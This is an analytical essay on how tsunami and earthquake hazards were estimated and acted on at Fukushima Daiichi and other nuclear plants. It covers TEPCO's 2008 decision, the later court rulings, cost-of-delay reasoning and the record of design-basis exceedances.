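Oddly, Epstein's start gives a higher rate for the empty record than for the one with three tsunamis. This is because it puts about 90 per cent of the initial probability on rates above once in 1,000 years, and an empty record of 399 years is too short to overcome that. With the alternative start, the empty record no longer gives the higher rate. The longer record gives nearly the same answer with either start, because its evidence outweighs the starting belief. At 1 in 10,000 a year, an analyst is always in the position shown in the second row, and the estimate depends mostly on the models and weights.

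### The study that TEPCO engineers presented in Miami

In July 2006, Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, from TEPCO and an affiliated engineering company, presented hazard curves in *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* at ICONE-14, a nuclear engineering conference in Miami. Their premise was that a tsunami may exceed the design height, whatever height is chosen. They built a logic tree and showed the mean curve with the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles to indicate how much the results varied across the tree's branches.

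The best-known result comes from a Reuters report, *Engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm plant* (Mail & Guardian, 2011), which dates the conference to 2007 instead of 2006. The researchers counted four earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more near the plant in 400 years (1611, 1677, 1793 and 1896). They found that a tsunami of 1 or 2 m was practically certain within 50 years, and put the chance of a tsunami of 6 m or more at about 10 per cent, "based on the most conservative assumptions".

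A 10 per cent chance in 50 years is a rate of about once in 475 years. International practice is to protect plants against events expected once in 10,000 years, so by this estimate a tsunami above TEPCO's design height was about 20 times too frequent. The phrase about conservative assumptions suggests that the figure comes from near the top of the range of curves rather than the mean. Even if the figure was ten times too high, the design height would still not have met international practice.

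However, a 6 m wave threatened only the pumps on the shore. Reuters gives no frequency for 10 m, the height that mattered for the reactor buildings, and nobody can calculate one from the 6 m figure alone because the frequency could fall steeply or gently between the two heights.

The study also covered only the height of the water. To estimate the risk of an accident, engineers also need the fragility of the plant, meaning the chance that its equipment fails at each height, and Takeda and colleagues noted that methods for estimating this were still under development. The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a government body that supported the regulator, later provided an estimate in a report published three months before the accident. According to Eco-Business' *Japan govt body detailed tsunami risks before March 11*, the organization found that a tsunami above about 7 m would almost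 certainly damage the core of a plant without a seawall. With a seawall, the threshold was about 15 m. When failure is that abrupt, the frequency of core damage from tsunamis is roughly the frequency at which water exceeds the threshold, which an analyst can read off the hazard curve.

The same organisation had produced a much milder figure in 2007. According to the Science Council of Japan's review of tsunami protection at Japanese plants, *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), the organisation calculated what flooding similar to that at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 would do in Japan. For reactors of the type used in Units 2 to 5 at Fukushima Daiichi, it put the chance of core damage in such a flood at 3.5 per cent. It assumed that the grid would recover within 8 to 24 hours, but in 2011 this took nine days.

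TEPCO did not use the Miami study to change the plant. In its chronology of tsunami estimates, TEPCO calls the work a trial analysis with a method that was still being developed. According to the chronology, JSCE took up HERP's 2002 forecast in its work on the probabilistic method, but the design height still came from the deterministic method, so the forecast could not affect it. A former staff member of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told Epstein that TEPCO had held back from using the probabilistic method because JSCE had not yet approved it.

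JSCE's committee finished its own account of the method in March 2009 but released it only in September 2011, as *Methods of Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*. According to its preface, the procedure for choosing faults does not yet take the 2011 earthquake into account.

### A later curve for the same coast

After the accident, Sugino and Iwabuchi of the new regulator and Imamura, a tsunami specialist at Tohoku University, tested how much the choice of earthquakes had affected the estimated hazard. In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method* (2017), they calculated two hazard curves for a point off Fukushima where the sea is 150 m deep, both as of 10 March 2011. The old curve used the earthquakes HERP had forecast before the accident. For the new one, they divided the Japan and Kuril Trenches into 22 segments and let neighbouring segments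 break together, which gave 93 possible earthquakes of magnitude 7.9 to 9.6.

| Exceedance frequency | Old curve | New curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 2 m | 4 m |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 3 m | 16 m |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 5 m | 25 m |

In Sugino and colleagues' simulation, the 2011 tsunami was 6.9 m high at this point. The old curve gives such a wave a frequency below 1 in a million a year, and the new one about 1 in 1,000. (The heights in the table suggest a slightly lower frequency for the new curve.) They attribute this roughly thousandfold difference to the old limit on magnitude.

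They had the benefit of hindsight, since the 2011 earthquake persuaded them to let so many segments break together. But anyone could have estimated the rates before the accident, because they came from a Gutenberg–Richter line fitted to earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 between 1980 and February 2011. When extended to magnitude 9, the line roughly matched HERP's later estimate of how often an earthquake like that of 2011 occurs.

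A tsunami roughly doubles in height between water 150 m deep and water 10 m deep, so the old curve's 3 m at this point corresponds to about 6 m near the shore. If a regulator had asked TEPCO in 2010 for the height with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and had accepted the earthquakes used for that curve, the answer would have been very close to the 6.1 m that the company already used.

That is hard to reconcile with the Miami study's rate of once in 475 years for 6 m, or with TEPCO's 2008 trial calculation, which gave up to 10.2 m at the seafront for an earthquake that HERP expected about once in 530 years. On the old curve, water of that height is much rarer, although the curve also includes HERP's earthquake. The most likely explanation is that the two calculations used different amounts of slip. Sugino and colleagues derived the slip from the forecast magnitude with standard formulas,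 whereas TEPCO's engineers moved a model of the 1896 earthquake, which had far more slip than its magnitude would suggest. Two competent teams could therefore accept the same forecast and reach very different frequencies for a 10 m wave.

### Would the calculation have exposed the danger?

Critics of TEPCO can cite the alarming number its own engineers calculated, while sceptics of the method can cite the old curve, on which the wave that destroyed the plant was a one-in-a-million event. Epstein makes both kinds of argument. He faults Japanese planners for ignoring the historical rate of large tsunamis, and he also distrusts logic trees because they can lead analysts to overlook extreme events. As an example of false comfort, he cites an official table from January 2011 of the chance of very strong shaking at each nuclear plant within 30 years. The table gave 0.0 per cent for Fukushima Daiichi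 and 0.6 per cent for neighbouring Fukushima Daini. Presumably 0.0 meant less than 0.05, but the table gave no range of uncertainty, and nearly all readers would have taken it to mean "never".

The sceptics are right that any single curve built on the accepted list of earthquakes would have repeated the error in the deterministic estimate and added a reassuring frequency to it. Since the accident, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers has called for probabilistic assessment alongside the deterministic kind, but making that change sooner would not by itself have avoided the error. The same caution applies to rules that rely on frequencies, such as a 2026 US proposal to define design-basis events by how often they occur. Japan's regulator has been careful on this point. *Proposal for Methods and Models on Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment* (Sugino and Iwabuchi, 2018) sets out the new method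 in full, but a notice at the front says that using it in safety reviews would require a separate decision.

The full set of curves showed the danger at Fukushima, both in the upper percentiles and in the branch for HERP's earthquake. An engineer who asked which branch produced most of the risk would have found it. The next question would have been how sure TEPCO was that HERP was wrong, and a company finds it harder to claim near-certainty when it has to give a number. The calculation could therefore have exposed the danger, provided that someone read more than the middle of the range and had the authority to act on it.

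TEPCO's vice-president, Sakae Muto, told Reuters after the accident that some people had warned of a larger tsunami but that, as he understood it, the experts had reached no consensus. Analysts use logic trees to handle this kind of disagreement, with separate branches for the differing views.

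## Deciding when a higher estimate requires action

TEPCO learned in about April 2008 that a tsunami might reach 15.7 m above O.P. at the southern end of the plant. It took no steps to protect the plant from a tsunami that high before one struck in March 2011. By then, both the company and its regulator, NISA, had known of HERP's forecast for more than eight years. No guideline specified how strong the evidence for a larger tsunami had to be to require a company to modify an operating plant.

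### The forecast and the re-check, 2002 to 2007

NISA was part of the economy ministry, whose minister could order a company to alter or stop using a plant that did not meet technical standards. The standards required protection wherever a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor. After HERP published its forecast in July 2002, the minister gave no such order. The government later argued in court that the minister's power did not extend to the basic design of a plant it had already licensed. In a 2022 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Mamoru Miura wrote that the government had misread the law and that the minister should have recognised the need for an order by about July 2003.

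Officials had some reason to hesitate. The Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the government inquiry's final report, explains that HERP added the warning about errors in its forecast at the request of the Cabinet Office's disaster management division. In March 2003 HERP graded its confidence in the forecast for the trench strip as C, or "somewhat low", for both location and probability. Miura answered that the low grades reflected the small number of recorded earthquakes, not any doubt at HERP that such an earthquake would happen somewhere in the strip.

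TEPCO also used JSCE's probabilistic method to estimate the chance of a tsunami above the design height. It arrived at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high. But the international goal for existing reactors, which Miura cites, is no more than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of operation. TEPCO's estimate therefore supported its conclusion only if the plant could survive a tsunami higher than its design height.

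A practical warning came in December 2004, when the Indian Ocean tsunami reached a nuclear plant at Kalpakkam, India. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the sea rose about 1.9 m above the pump house floor and flooded the pumps, but the operators shut the reactor down safely.

In September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote Japan's safety guides, revised its earthquake guide to include a specific requirement for tsunamis for the first time. A plant had to keep its safety functions even in a tsunami that was extremely rare but still reasonable to expect during the plant's life. That same month, NISA told all plant owners to check their existing reactors against the guide. The guide contained detailed rules for shaking but no method or target frequency for tsunamis, so each company had to decide what "extremely rare" meant. A timeline from TEPCO in Nuclear Engineering International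 shows that the company's interim report of March 2008 left out tsunamis, which TEPCO intended to cover in its final report.

### The decision of July 2008

An affiliated company did the trial calculation for this re-check. It estimated flood depths of about 2.6 m near the Unit 4 reactor building and 2 m near the Unit 4 turbine building, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022). TEPCO's staff then considered countermeasures, and some pointed out that a sea wall would be difficult, slow and expensive to build. In July, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask JSCE to study HERP's forecast before TEPCO did anything else.

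TEPCO's staff later gave the National Research Council three reasons for not acting on the higher estimates: no magnitude 8 earthquake was on record off Fukushima, neither the Japan Society of Civil Engineers nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and researchers had not settled the extent of the Jōgan earthquake's source. The second reason is only partly true, because the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, had assumed such a source. All three reasons show only that the danger was unproven.

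The National Research Council found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had responded quickly to other hazards. After an earthquake affected its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped the operators in 2011. TEPCO had also raised the shore pumps when its tsunami estimate rose to 5.7 m, and again when it reached 6.1 m. Those increases needed only modest work. TEPCO asked for more research on the one increase that might have required rebuilding the harbour front.

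### The Jōgan warning and the meeting of 7 March 2011

Kenji Satake explained the Jōgan research to NISA in February 2009. That June, a panel of experts discussed TEPCO's interim report, and Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami specialist at a government research institute, asked why the report didn't mention the Jōgan tsunami. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reports that Okamura called the omission "unacceptable". NISA approved the interim report in July, on the understanding that TEPCO would respond appropriately as the research progressed.

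TEPCO asked JSCE to study the Jōgan tsunami as well, and surveyed the coast for sand the tsunami had left. JSCE expected to finish in 2012 and publish a new method in 2013. Companies would recalculate their wave heights and, if necessary, start building only after that. TEPCO did not set an interim level of protection.

On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO gave NISA a three-page paper, stamped "handle with care", on studies suggesting that a tsunami could reach 10 m. TEPCO promised to review tsunami preparations at all its plants by mid-April and to produce a new assessment of Fukushima by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake safety section, had called the meeting after hearing about the Jōgan research, and told Kageyama that he had never seen the figures before. He recalled telling TEPCO that it needed to respond quickly if the figures were right. The meeting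 lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and NISA ordered no action.

In the paper, TEPCO cited 2010 research by Yuichi Namegaya, who called for another two or three years to reassess the danger. Namegaya told Kageyama that earlier studies had already made the danger clear and that only its extent was uncertain. Most research on rare earthquakes ends with a request for more data, so a company that waits for the experts to finish may never have to act.

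### What Tokai Daini did with a new estimate

The owner of Tokai Daini, a plant further south, acted sooner on a smaller change in its tsunami estimate. After Ibaraki Prefecture published a new estimate in 2007, the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps, finishing only days before the 2011 tsunami. According to the National Research Council, the wall was 6.1 m high and the wave was 5.4 m.

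The earthquake cut all three of the plant's grid connections, so its cooling depended on three emergency generators, which needed seawater for their own cooling. One generator's seawater pump still flooded, presumably because water got in another way, and that generator stopped. The other two kept running until grid power returned on 13 March. If their pumps had flooded too, the plant would have been in station blackout.

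The comparison is not entirely fair to TEPCO. Ibaraki's plan implied a tsunami height of only 4.7 m at Fukushima Daiichi, below TEPCO's own figure, so it gave the company no reason to act. Raising a pump wall is also much easier than protecting a site against 15.7 m of water. But Tokai Daini's owner, unlike TEPCO, made an affordable improvement without waiting for experts to agree on the largest possible tsunami.

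### What TEPCO could have done in 2008

The National Research Council distinguishes extensive work on the harbour front from less disruptive changes, and Acton and Hibbs list similar measures. The costs in this table are relative.

| Measure | Cost | Time | Likely effect in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea wall built for the 2008 calculation | Highest | Years | Less water on the site, but probably not a dry site |
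| Watertight doors and sealed openings | Much lower | Much less than a wall | Could have kept generators and switchgear dry if strong enough |
| Generators, batteries and switchgear on high ground | Moderate | Less than a wall | Power available whatever the flood level, if the cables and panels in the buildings also worked |
| Protected seawater pumps, or another way to remove heat | Moderate | Less than a wall | Cooling for the reactors and for most of the generators |
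| Temporary shutdown | Lost electricity | Almost immediate | Less decay heat and more time, but still a need for cooling |

The two generators that survived the flood at Units 2 and 4 were of little use without working switchgear. Extra generators would have had the same problem, so one dry switchgear room might have been more useful than several new generators.

In June 2022, the Supreme Court considered whether such measures would have worked, in a case brought by evacuees seeking compensation from the state. The majority reasoned that an order from the minister would have led TEPCO to build a sea wall, because keeping water off the site was the normal method in Japan. The company would have designed the wall for the calculated tsunami, which flooded the site mainly from the south-east. In 2011 the water also came from the east and was up to 5.5 m deep around the buildings, about twice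 the calculated depth. The majority concluded that much the same accident might well have happened anyway.

Miura disagreed about the wall because the calculation had put the water in the harbour at around 10 m, the same height as the ground, so a designer who left the east side open would have had almost no margin for error. His stronger argument was that a wall would take years to build. TEPCO could not leave the generators exposed in the meantime, so it would have had to seal the buildings or consider shutting down the reactors. The majority found no sign that plants in Japan had relied on sealed buildings as their main defence against tsunamis, but the method was familiar. TEPCO had made parts of Fukushima Daini watertight after 2002, and Acton and Hibbs report that European plants strengthened flood protection after the flood at Blayais in 1999.

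The majority is probably right that a wall alone would have failed. Sealing the buildings would have had a better chance of working, because the tsunami did no serious damage to the main buildings' walls and columns and got in through doors, air intakes and other openings. Success would have depended on how much margin the engineers allowed. The pressure of still water at the foot of a door is proportional to the water's depth, so a door built for 2.6 m would face about twice its design pressure in 5.5 m of water, even without the force of the current and debris. The National Research Council suggests that these measures might not have saved the plant but might have reduced the damage and given the operators more time.

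Justice Koichi Kusano, who agreed with the majority, concluded that the plant would probably have survived the smaller tsunami that HERP had forecast, even without new protection. An earthquake like that of 1896 shakes the land only weakly, so grid power would probably have continued. Units 1 and 2 were far enough from the point where the water came in to keep most of their electrical equipment. Unit 3 was taking power through Unit 2 on the day of the accident because of construction work. Unit 4's fuel was in a storage pool, where it stayed under water for more than eight days without a refill in the real accident. An engineer in 2008 could not have counted on any of these coincidences. Kusano was horrified that the result depended on them, and added that this was a strong reason to find that the state had neglected its duty.

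### The cost of waiting

The expected cost of a delay can be estimated by multiplying the chance of a disaster during it by the size of the loss. If a tsunami high enough to wreck the plant comes once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of at least one during a three-year delay is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 per cent. In the shareholders' case described below, the shareholders claimed more than 23 trillion yen, and a court put the damage to TEPCO at 13.3 trillion. For a loss between those figures, such as 20 trillion yen, the expected cost of the delay is 0.003 × 20 trillion, or 60 billion yen.

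| Assumed frequency | Chance in three years | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 530 years (HERP is right) | 0.57% | 113 billion yen |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.30% | 60 billion yen |
| Once in 5,300 years (HERP has a one in ten chance of being right) | 0.06% | 11 billion yen |
| Once in 10,000 years (TEPCO's estimate) | 0.03% | 6 billion yen |

The table assumes that every such tsunami causes the full loss, which is too pessimistic for the smaller ones. But three years is too short a delay to assume, because TEPCO expected JSCE's new method in 2013, five years after the decision, and would then have needed time to build. If such a tsunami occurs once in 1,000 years on average, five years of exposure has an expected cost of 100 billion yen. A wall's long construction time does not justify waiting, because starting three years late leaves the plant exposed for three more years.

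A delay can still be worthwhile if the research might show that the work is unnecessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sealing the buildings costs 10 billion yen and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. If the disaster is expected once in 1,000 years, a three-year delay costs 30 billion yen in expected losses and can save at most 10 billion, so waiting is a mistake even if the study is certain to show that sealing is unnecessary. For someone who gives HERP only a one in ten chance of being right, the delay costs about 6 billion yen. Waiting would then make sense if the study were likely to settle the matter, but that was unlikely because the written record for this coast covers only about 400 years. The case for studying first is much stronger for a wall costing hundreds of billions of yen, but TEPCO could have sealed the buildings while it studied the wall.

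TEPCO also did not bear the whole loss. Japanese law makes a plant's owner liable for nuclear damage even without fault, but Justice Hiroyuki Kanno noted in the 2022 ruling that the owner must hold only 120 billion yen in insurance or deposits per site. That is 0.6 per cent of 20 trillion yen. By the time of the ruling, the state had provided about 10 trillion yen to help TEPCO pay compensation. An owner that expects the state to cover most of a very large loss has less reason to spend money on preventing it, so the regulator's decision mattered as much as TEPCO's.

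### What the inquiries concluded

The parliamentary inquiry, known as NAIIC, concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and the authorities could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

The government's own inquiry gave more attention to the state of the science. The seismologists it interviewed largely agreed that their field had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake at the Japan Trench, but said that opinion had been split over HERP's forecast.

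Acton and Hibbs, writing independently of both inquiries, found that NISA had never reviewed the calculation behind the 5.7 m figure or updated the plant's licence to include it, although the new level was above the shore pumps. They suggest several causes: NISA was not independent of the industry or of the officials who promoted nuclear power, the industry concentrated on earthquake shaking at the expense of other hazards, and many people in the industry believed a severe accident could not happen.

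The disagreement among seismologists explains why TEPCO's managers doubted the 15.7 m tsunami estimate, but not why NISA's earthquake safety chief first saw the higher estimates almost three years after TEPCO obtained them. Reporting them would have taken TEPCO almost no effort and would have let the regulator judge whether waiting was acceptable.

### What the courts decided

Courts have considered the same events in three kinds of case, with different defendants and different legal tests.

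| Date | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three former executives criminally negligent? | No |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the state compensate evacuees? | No, by three to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Must former executives compensate TEPCO? | Yes, 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal negligence, on appeal | No |
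| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal negligence, final appeal | No |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Compensation to TEPCO, on appeal | No |

In the 2022 case on state liability, the Supreme Court ruled only that the evacuees had not shown that an order would have prevented the accident. It did not decide whether officials should have foreseen the tsunami. Shinsuke Toyonaga, a lawyer quoted by Stars and Stripes (2022), criticised the court for giving no unified view on the HERP forecast, which had been a main point of dispute. The Sendai High Court had found in 2020 that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen water above the level of the site. According to a case summary published by MEXT (2026), another court found such a tsunami foreseeable, but not to a high degree, and gave the state wide discretion over how to respond.

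The criminal case began with a complaint from residents in 2012. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers indicted Muto, fellow vice-president Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata in 2016. The charges concerned injuries at the plant and the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. Takekuro testified at the trial that it was hard to deal with "uncertain and obscure" issues, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. The District Court acquitted all three men and doubted that HERP's forecast was objectively reliable. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025. Those acquittals became final the following week, according to The Japan Times (2025).

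Shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the judges found HERP's forecast to have considerable scientific reliability and held that a nuclear operator must prevent even remotely possible accidents. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on 6 June 2025. According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

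Lower courts have since followed the 2022 ruling that the state was not liable. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 103 evacuees about 90 million yen but found the government not liable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). TEPCO keeps losing such cases because victims don't have to prove that it was at fault.

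### Why a criminal court needs more evidence than an engineer

An engineer deciding whether to spend money on protection should act on much weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to convict. Unnecessary protection wastes only the cost of the work, whereas failing to act can cost thousands of times as much. A court requires strong proof because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and it has to judge defendants by what they could have known at the time.

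The invented figures for sealing the buildings show how weak it can be. If the plant will run for another 20 years, the work is worth its price when

frequency × 20 years × 20 trillion yen × 0.5 > 10 billion yen

which is true for any frequency above once in 20,000 years. HERP's forecast implied once in 530 years. An engineer who gave that forecast only a 3 per cent chance of being right, and assumed that otherwise there was no danger, should still have sealed the buildings. No court would convict anyone for ignoring a forecast that had a 3 per cent chance of being right.

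The evidence required also depends on the action being considered. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, quotes the High Court's concern that halting the plant would have disrupted the electricity supply and raised prices. A judge who sees shutdown as the main alternative will reasonably want strong evidence of danger. Engineers had cheaper options, each of which needed less evidence to justify than a shutdown.

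The acquittals therefore do not show that TEPCO's decision was good engineering. A low threshold for action by engineers also does not make Muto's request for a study a crime. The District Court's 2022 judgment came closest to the engineer's standard because it required action against remote dangers. The High Court required pressing evidence, which seismologists can rarely provide for an earthquake that occurs once in several hundred years.

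## Checking whether a hazard estimate can be trusted

NISA never reviewed the calculation behind TEPCO's 5.7 m tsunami estimate, so for nine years nobody outside the company tested it. An outsider can test a hazard estimate in three ways: count how often real events have exceeded similar estimates, repeat the estimate with current methods, or inspect the original calculations. Only inspecting the calculations is likely to reveal that a company has cheated. At the Hamaoka nuclear plant, the regulator reviewed an estimate of earthquake shaking for nine years without discovering that the plant's operator had rigged it.

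### Events that exceeded their design levels

If engineers choose design levels that are exceeded on average once in 10,000 years, a hundred plants running for 40 years should have a total of 0.4 exceedances on average. The table lists some of the exceedances between 1999 and 2011. The shaking values are peak accelerations at the base of the reactor buildings.

| Plant and date | Hazard | Design level | Observed |
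|---|---|---|---|
| Blayais, France, December 1999 | Storm flood | 5.2 m (top of dyke) | Waves over the dyke |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 1, July 2007 | Shaking | 273 gal | 680 gal |
| North Anna, US, August 2011 | Shaking | 0.12 g (118 gal) | 0.26 g (255 gal) |
| Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2, March 2011 | Shaking | 438 gal | 550 gal |
| Onagawa Unit 3, March 2011 | Shaking | 512 gal | 573 gal |
| Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011 | Tsunami | 5.7 m | 14 to 15 m |
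| Fukushima Daini, March 2011 | Tsunami | 5.2 m | 6.5 to 7 m |
| Tokai Daini, March 2011 | Tsunami | 4.9 m | 5.0 to 5.4 m |

The designers of the Blayais plant, on the Gironde estuary, had allowed for a high tide and a storm surge but not for the waves a gale could raise on top of them. When the plant flooded, water ran through underground galleries into rooms that held safety pumps and disabled several pumps. EDF, the plant's owner, had concluded in 1998 that the dyke should be half a metre higher, but had postponed the work.

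The earthquake near TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant had a magnitude of only about 6.8. Epstein puts the accelerations there at 200 to 300 per cent above the design basis, which is too high for most of the plant if taken literally. At Unit 1 the shaking was 2.5 times the design value, or 150 per cent above it. TEPCO later raised the design motion in the bedrock at Units 1 to 4 from 450 to 2,300 gal, partly because soft, folded layers under the plant had amplified the seismic waves.

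A similar surprise occurred at Hamaoka in August 2009. An earthquake under Suruga Bay shook Unit 5 nearly three times as hard as Units 1 to 4 on the same site, according to Kamisawa (2026), *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*. Investigators traced the difference to soft ground beneath Unit 5. The shaking there exceeded the smaller of the unit's two design earthquakes at some frequencies, so it is a borderline case of exceeding the design basis. The owner, Chubu Electric Power, now uses separate design motions for the two parts of the site, which its January 2024 slides give as 1,200 gal for Units 1 to 4 and 2,094 gal for Unit 5.

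The March 2011 earthquake and tsunami tested the design values of four nuclear plants at once. According to figures the American Nuclear Society compiled from the Japanese government's report, shaking at the base exceeded the design value at six of the 14 reactors, three at Fukushima Daiichi and all three at Onagawa. The tsunami exceeded the design level at every plant except Onagawa, where the water stayed about 0.6 m below the design level of 13.6 m.

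### How surprising the count is

In 2015, the city of Hakodate was suing to stop construction of a nuclear plant across the strait. Its lawyers told the Tokyo District Court that shaking had exceeded the design motion at Japanese plants six times in ten years. In 2014, a court in Fukui had counted five such cases at four plants. Some of the cases came from the same earthquake, but at least four earthquakes were involved: one in 2005, two in 2007 and one in 2011.

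Japan had 17 commercial nuclear sites, so ten years is 170 site-years. The 1990s studies cited by the IAEA estimated that the typical interval between exceedances at a site was 10,000 years, and the shortest 1,000. Even with the shortest interval, the expected number of exceedances in 170 site-years is only 0.17. If earthquakes strike at random, the chance of four or more exceedances is about 1 in 33,000.

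That calculation exaggerates the case, because Hakodate's lawyers chose a period that began just before the first exceedance. Counting from 1966, when Japan's first commercial plant began operating, is fairer and gives roughly 600 site-years.

| Period | Site-years | Chance of four or more, if the true interval is 1,000 years | If it is 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2015 | 170 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 290 million |
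| 1966 to 2015 | 600 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 2 million |

The definition of an exceedance also inflates the count. Engineers compare the observed and design motions at many frequencies, in three directions and at several reactors, and a plant is counted even if it exceeds the design in only one of these comparisons. In 2005, Onagawa exceeded its design motion over only part of the frequency range. Excluding such cases would bring the rate below one in 300, but it would still be hard to believe that the typical Japanese design motion was a once-in-10,000-years event.

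The count of exceedances is much less informative for the United States. About 65 sites had accumulated some 2,000 site-years by 2011. If each site's design level were exceeded on average once in 10,000 years, the chance of at least one exceedance in that time would be 18 per cent. North Anna was the first operating US plant to experience shaking beyond its design earthquake, and one such case is consistent with either good or poor estimates.

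Hakodate's lawyers blamed the Japanese exceedances on the practice of basing design motions on the average shaking in past earthquakes. Shaking varies widely around that average, and about half of earthquakes exceed it. Engineers add allowances for uncertainty, but if the allowances are smaller than the variation, exceedances will be common even when the calculations are correct.

Three of the four earthquakes happened before March 2011, and one of them struck a TEPCO plant. They were a good reason to distrust Japanese estimates of shaking. They were weaker evidence about tsunami estimates, which engineers made by a different method, and no tsunami had yet exceeded the design level at a Japanese plant.

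### Whether survival counts in the estimate's favour

Most of these plants had little damage to their safety equipment, and the nuclear industry often cites this in response to the count. Epstein found no major damage to safety systems at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. North Anna lost its grid supply and one of its four emergency generators, but both reactors shut down safely, and the NRC let them restart less than three months later. The American Nuclear Society relied partly on experience at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa when it judged the excess shaking of 2011 too small to matter.

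Equipment can withstand stronger shaking than it was designed for, because designers assume weaker steel and concrete than builders supply and keep stresses well below the point of collapse. Peak acceleration can also overstate how destructive an earthquake is. At North Anna, the strong shaking lasted only about three seconds, and much of its energy was at high frequencies, which do little harm to heavy structures.

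Surviving an earthquake is evidence that a plant was strong, not that the hazard estimate was right. Engineers include margin to cover poor welds, ageing and errors in their own calculations. If an underestimated earthquake uses up some of that margin, less remains for those other problems. Epstein similarly argues that an absence of accidents depends largely on luck, and that near misses do not show that a plant is safe.

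Margin against shaking also does not protect equipment from flooding. A pump built for 273 gal may survive 680 gal, but an ordinary electrical panel fails once seawater reaches it. At Blayais, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini, water disabled safety equipment in rooms that the designers had assumed would stay dry.

### The US estimates, done again

On 12 March 2012, the NRC asked every operating US plant to re-estimate its earthquake and flood hazards, using the data and methods the NRC would require for a new reactor. Designers had set most of the original hazard levels in the 1960s and 1970s. Since 2005, NRC staff had suspected that earthquake hazards in the central and eastern states were higher than the designers had believed.

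The American Nuclear Society wrote that US plants are designed for the most severe natural events of the last 10,000 years, so a flood and earthquake far beyond the design basis should not happen there. The NRC's less demanding rule requires designers to consider the most severe events in the area's historical record, with enough margin to allow for the record's short length. In the eastern United States, the written record covers about 400 years.

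The owners had to consider floods from rain falling on the site, rivers, dam failures, storm surges and tsunamis, among other causes. In 2019, Bloomberg reporters reviewed the owners' correspondence with the NRC and found that 54 of about 60 plants faced at least one kind of flood larger than the one in their design basis.

| Cause of flood | Plants where the new estimate exceeded the design basis |
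|---|---|
| Intense rain on the site | 53 |
| Rivers and streams | 25 |
| Storm surge | 19 |
| At least one cause | 54 |

The total of 54 does not by itself prove that the old estimates were biased. Suppose the old estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, and each plant faced three independent kinds of flood. The chance that at least one new estimate at a given plant would be higher than the old one is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent, so about 53 of the 60 plants would have at least one higher estimate.

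The figures for each cause are more useful. If the old estimates for rain had been unbiased, the new ones should have been higat about 30 plants, but they were higher at 53. The designers had therefore systematically underestimated rain, often because they had never treated heavy rain on the site as a separate cause of flooding. The new estimates for rivers were higher at 25 plants, which is fewer than half, so there is no sign of the same bias. The counts also do not show how dangerous the differences are. Heavy rain may put a few centimetres of water against a door for an hour, which sandbags or a better seal can keep out, but it is harder to protect a plant from a river several metres above its design level.

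To re-estimate earthquake hazards, plant owners in the central and eastern states used a new regional model of where and how often earthquakes occur. The NRC then asked the owners of about 20 sites for a full assessment of the risk that an earthquake would damage the core. The new estimates of ground motion exceeded the design motion at more sites than that at some frequencies, often high ones that mainly threaten small devices such as relays. The new estimates did not lead the NRC to close any plants, and it later wrote a rule on how owners should protect against hazards beyond the design basis.

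Repeating an estimate is a good check only if the result could have come out differently. US plant owners had to adopt new data, and NRC staff reviewed their results. TEPCO's 2009 revision of its tsunami estimate kept the same assumed earthquakes, so its close agreement with the old figure was only weak evidence that the old figure was right.

### The simulations at Hamaoka

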